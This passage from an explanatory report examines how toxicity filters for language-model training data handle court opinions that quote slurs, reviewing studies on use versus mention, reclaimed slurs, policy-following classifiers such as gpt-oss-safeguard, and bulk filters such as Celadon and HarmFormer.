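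Li and colleagues explain the result with a measure they call entanglement. A model represents features of text, such as toxicity, as directions in a space, and it has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If v<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of feature i, then

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>| over all other features j

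A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. Steering along a highly entangled direction also changes other features. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They found signs of the same effect in Olmo-1B. After the model was trained on 4chan data, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from its activations more accurately.

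This complicates both parts of the legal standard. If a model benefits from reading outright abuse, there is less reason to remove intended slurs. That benefit doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for keeping quoted slurs, because 4chan posts are mostly direct abuse and the study did not test quotations. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

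Other work suggests that the value of filtering depends on what a developer wants to prevent. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. Filtering has not protected as durably against toxicity. One hypothesis is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

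Some researchers now rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses a general language model to remove offensive content while keeping the useful information. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also uses a smaller model, trained on toxic text, to steer the rewriting model away from toxic words. It reports less toxic models and rewritten text that largely keeps its original meaning. Rewriting could suit forum posts, but it would alter the evidence in a court opinion. The rewritten opinion might still record that a supervisor insulted the plaintiff, but it would omit what he called her, and the case may depend on that word.

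## Can a filter learn the courts' distinctions from text?

Henderson and colleagues argue that researchers can learn filtering rules from the Pile of Law itself, but their evidence concerns privacy, where courts and agencies decide whether to print a person's name. For toxicity, they only tested filters that other people had built.

### What the privacy experiments found

One experiment used decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals in US immigration cases. Some decisions give the applicant's full name, while others use initials as a pseudonym, as in "Matter of A-B-C-". The authors split the decisions into paragraphs and masked words that refer to the applicant, such as "respondent". They labelled each paragraph by whether the decision's heading used a pseudonym, then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict the label from the masked text.

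The model reached an F1 of about 80% on paragraphs outside its training data. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "pseudonym" predictions that were right, with recall, the share of real pseudonym paragraphs that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common pseudonyms were. If two-thirds of the paragraphs came from decisions with pseudonyms, a model that always predicted "pseudonym" would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80%.

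In a more informative follow-up test, the authors took short biographies without names or pronouns from an unrelated dataset and added a sentence about the person to the beginning of each. The model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the sentence mentioned asylum or torture, and less likely when it mentioned a crime. Federal regulations similarly restrict disclosure about asylum claims but allow it in connection with criminal proceedings. However, the words most strongly associated with pseudonyms included general legal vocabulary as well as terms about asylum. The authors took this as a sign that something other than the privacy rule still influenced the results.

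Another experiment used about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that call a litigant "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". For each sentence, the authors made 100 versions with ordinary names and compared how well each version fitted a model's predictions. The model trained on the Pile of Law favored "Jane Doe" by about 3 points more than a standard BERT model did. The scores are sums of log-probabilities, so 3 points is a ratio of about 20 if the logarithms are natural. The legal model also slightly favored "Jane Doe" in biographies that had no pseudonyms, but its advantage remained after the authors allowed for this.

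Legal sources can also follow different rules for naming people. "Pile of Law" compares two agencies that both assess disabilities, and reports a physician's name in about 26% of the Department of Labor's decisions but 0.36% of those from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. It suggests that the public has more interest in knowing doctors' names in workers' compensation cases, where fraud by physicians is more common. A filter trained on one agency's decisions would therefore learn a different rule from one trained on the other's.

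### Why toxicity is harder to learn

The immigration experiment worked because each decision's heading records whether the board chose to name the applicant. Opinions contain no such record of the offensive words a judge left out. The phrase "a racial epithet" is a clue that the judge omitted a word, but there is no clue when the judge omits the whole remark.

If professional rules keep lawyers and judges from using slurs, as the authors say, the distinctions will be even harder to learn, because modern legal text will contain few examples of what a filter should remove. Most examples would come from older documents, and a model trained on them might learn to treat archaic prose as a sign of toxicity.

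The labels would therefore have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from people who read the passages. Two passages the authors printed for their experiment on surrounding text show what a training set might contain.

| | Quoted passage | Directly used passage |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An opinion reproduces anti-gay slurs from protesters' signs | An opinion describes the appellant as homosexual and adds an epithet |
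| Whose words | The protesters' | The court's |
| Clues in the text | Quotation marks, the phrase "signs reading" and a citation | No quotation marks and no other speaker |
| Label if any slur counts | Toxic | Toxic |
| Label if only direct use counts | Not toxic | Toxic |
| What the authors' proposal implies | Keep | Remove |

A model could learn to use clues such as the citation to tell the two passages apart. The citation gives the source of the quoted words, and online posts usually lack one.

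Other passages would be harder to label. One that the authors classed as a quotation blames "Jew thugs" for nearly every robbery in a city. The printed extract contains only the quoted writer's own sentences, so only the quotation marks show that a court is quoting. Both annotators and a filter would need more of the opinion to label it correctly. They would also need information about the setting, because the same words could come from a judge, a witness or an exhibit.

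Courts and legislatures do make some official decisions about offensive words. A judge asked to strike "scandalous" matter from a pleading rules on particular passages. Under a House of Representatives rule, members' unparliamentary words may stay in its records unless the House permits or orders their removal. Such rulings would resemble the pseudonym labels more closely than anything in the toxicity experiments does, but they would cover only material that somebody had objected to.

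The Pile of Law authors acknowledge that their experiments were meant to demonstrate an approach and "set a research agenda". They expect the learned filters would need more work before anyone could apply them to text far outside the legal domain, and the biographies are their only test on such text. Because their sources are mostly American and they have no measure of implicit bias, labels based on their approach would mainly cover explicit slurs under American norms.

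In *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, who argues for building AI systems that follow the law, calls the result of the privacy experiments "a very weak form of legal rule-learning", because the models picked up trends in legal data without explicitly analyzing the legal consequences of an action. He still found the result encouraging, because his earlier reasons for expecting legal data to help make AI systems safer were mainly theoretical. His description fits the immigration model well. It associates torture with pseudonyms, but it has no access to the regulation and would make the same predictions if the regulation changed.

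### The 2024 study of use and mention

Two years later, Zheng and Dan Jurafsky, another Pile of Law author, worked with Gligorić and colleagues to test directly whether models can tell use from mention. They used hateful or misleading online statements, paired with replies that oppose them. The replies often repeat words from the original statement, with an average overlap of 3.4 consecutive words.

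The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language. GPT-4, then one of the best models available, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake with hate speech only 4% of the time.

They then used models and filters to classify each text as hateful or not. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that a system flagged, and the miss rate is the share of hateful statements that it did not flag.

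| System | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Errors on the two tasks were related. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly recognized as mentions.

GPT-4 did worse on replies with quotation marks, the usual sign of a mention in court opinions. It wrongly flagged 29% of such replies to hate speech and 7% of the others. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Few replies had quotation marks, and the difference for hate speech was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), but the pattern was similar for misinformation (25% against 10%, p = 0.027).

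How often GPT-4 wrongly flagged a reply also depended on the group discussed. The rate was 12% for replies about Jewish people and about 1% for those about women. Discrimination opinions have to name the groups involved, so such errors would affect some types of case more than others.

To reduce the errors, the researchers gave GPT-4 new instructions that defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step. False positives on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, false positives fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Either the examples alone or the definition and instruction alone achieved roughly half of the improvement for hate speech.

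GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The test is also limited in what it can show about courts, whatever the model, because every reply in it opposes the statement it mentions, and a model could do well by detecting disagreement. Judges summarizing testimony often quote slurs without comment, and the study includes no such neutral quotations.

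### Newer tests of quoted and reclaimed slurs

The same problem is more serious in the test from *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026), which covers misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The researchers generated 416 sentences from templates, including 72 pairs in which the same slur appears in a misogynistic sentence and a harmless one. The best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of these pairs. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but the researchers had also used it to write the test, so it had already been exposed to the design.

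Their main example labels "She was called [SLUR]" as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong" as harmless. Under the courts' standard, both are mentions. The first has almost the same form as a judge's report of what a supervisor called the plaintiff, so a filter with a perfect score on this test could still delete such a report. The frontier model gave the expected label to two templates that report a slur without condemning it, but it did mark both as borderline.

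*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested systems on slurs that can be harmless for a different reason, because members of the targeted group have reclaimed them. It compared the judgments of eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, with those of community members on 300 posts. Agreement was low, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Most of the systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were from 2024, so newer models may do better.

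Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, improved the most, with its F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average estimate of the likelihood that a post broke the rules fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13). Chance and Chang conclude that it had become more lenient overall and was not much better at telling the two apart. A developer who added "quotations are allowed" to a filter's instructions would need to check for the same effect by counting the abuse it missed as well as the quotations it no longer flagged.

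### Filters that apply a written rule

A filter that can follow written instructions might not need to learn the courts' rule from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a text, and classify the text under that policy. An ordinary classifier has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, as the immigration model did from case headings. With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, a developer could write that a slur should stay when a court quotes it as evidence, and could revise the wording without retraining the model.

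*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model had an accuracy of 46.3% in OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general model. These figures look low because a text counted as correct only if the model matched the expected label under every policy in the prompt. With five policies and independent errors, for example, an accuracy of 86% on each policy would produce an overall score of about 47%. The other tests used an older moderation dataset and messages to a chatbot, so they don't show how well the models would handle court records.

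According to OpenAI, this method is slow and expensive to run on large amounts of text, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. Somebody would still have to label legal passages to check the results, although testing a filter takes far fewer labels than training one.

### Filters for large collections of text

Large models are slow, so some developers use one to label a sample of text and then train a smaller model to imitate its labels. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Toxicity of the Commons* to build Celadon, the filter for old public-domain documents. They cite the Pile of Law paper's criticism that existing filters ignore context. Word lists fail on their material too. For example, they found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or other animal in one collection of historical newspapers.

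They had Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, after checking its scores against a small set of hand-labelled passages. A text that mentions a stereotype "in an objective way" scores 0, and one that promotes hatred or disenfranchisement of a group scores 3. The human annotators ignored slurs when scoring so that the filter wouldn't be too sensitive to particular words.

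This scale covers a case that the professional rules on epithets miss. Read literally, it would give the *Dred Scott* sentence on citizenship a high score. The statute quoted in *Loving* would score 0 if the labelling model correctly classified the quotation as only reporting. These scores would reverse the ranking that all four filters gave the two sentences in 2022. However, the training passages came from cultural heritage collections, mainly books and newspapers, and Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violence. This could cause many false positives in criminal appeals, which have to describe violent acts.

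Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama 3.1, according to *Common Corpus*. Ten million passages would therefore take about 8 hours with Celadon and 340 with Llama 3.1. A team with several machines could run the larger model on a legal collection, but could hardly run it on trillions of tokens of web text.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers describe HarmFormer, a filter for web pages. It separates "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss or report it, so that developers can remove only the toxic ones. The researchers trained it on about 253,000 pages that they had labeled with GPT-4o. HarmFormer takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time, twice RoBERTa's limit.

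HarmFormer's F1 for toxic pages was 0.85 overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence. In that category its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten pages it flagged were not toxic according to GPT-4o's labels. Mendu and colleagues found that most false positives were pages that only reported an incident or a hateful statement. GPT-4o had also mistaken such pages for toxic ones, which added errors to the training labels. A court opinion in a harassment case similarly reports hateful statements, so it is the kind of text this filter handles worst.

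None of these developers trained a filter on legal norms, and there appears to be no published toxicity filter trained on courts' decisions about offensive language. Celadon was trained on labels from Llama 3.1, HarmFormer on labels from GPT-4o, and the classifiers used for the Common Pile on forum comments.
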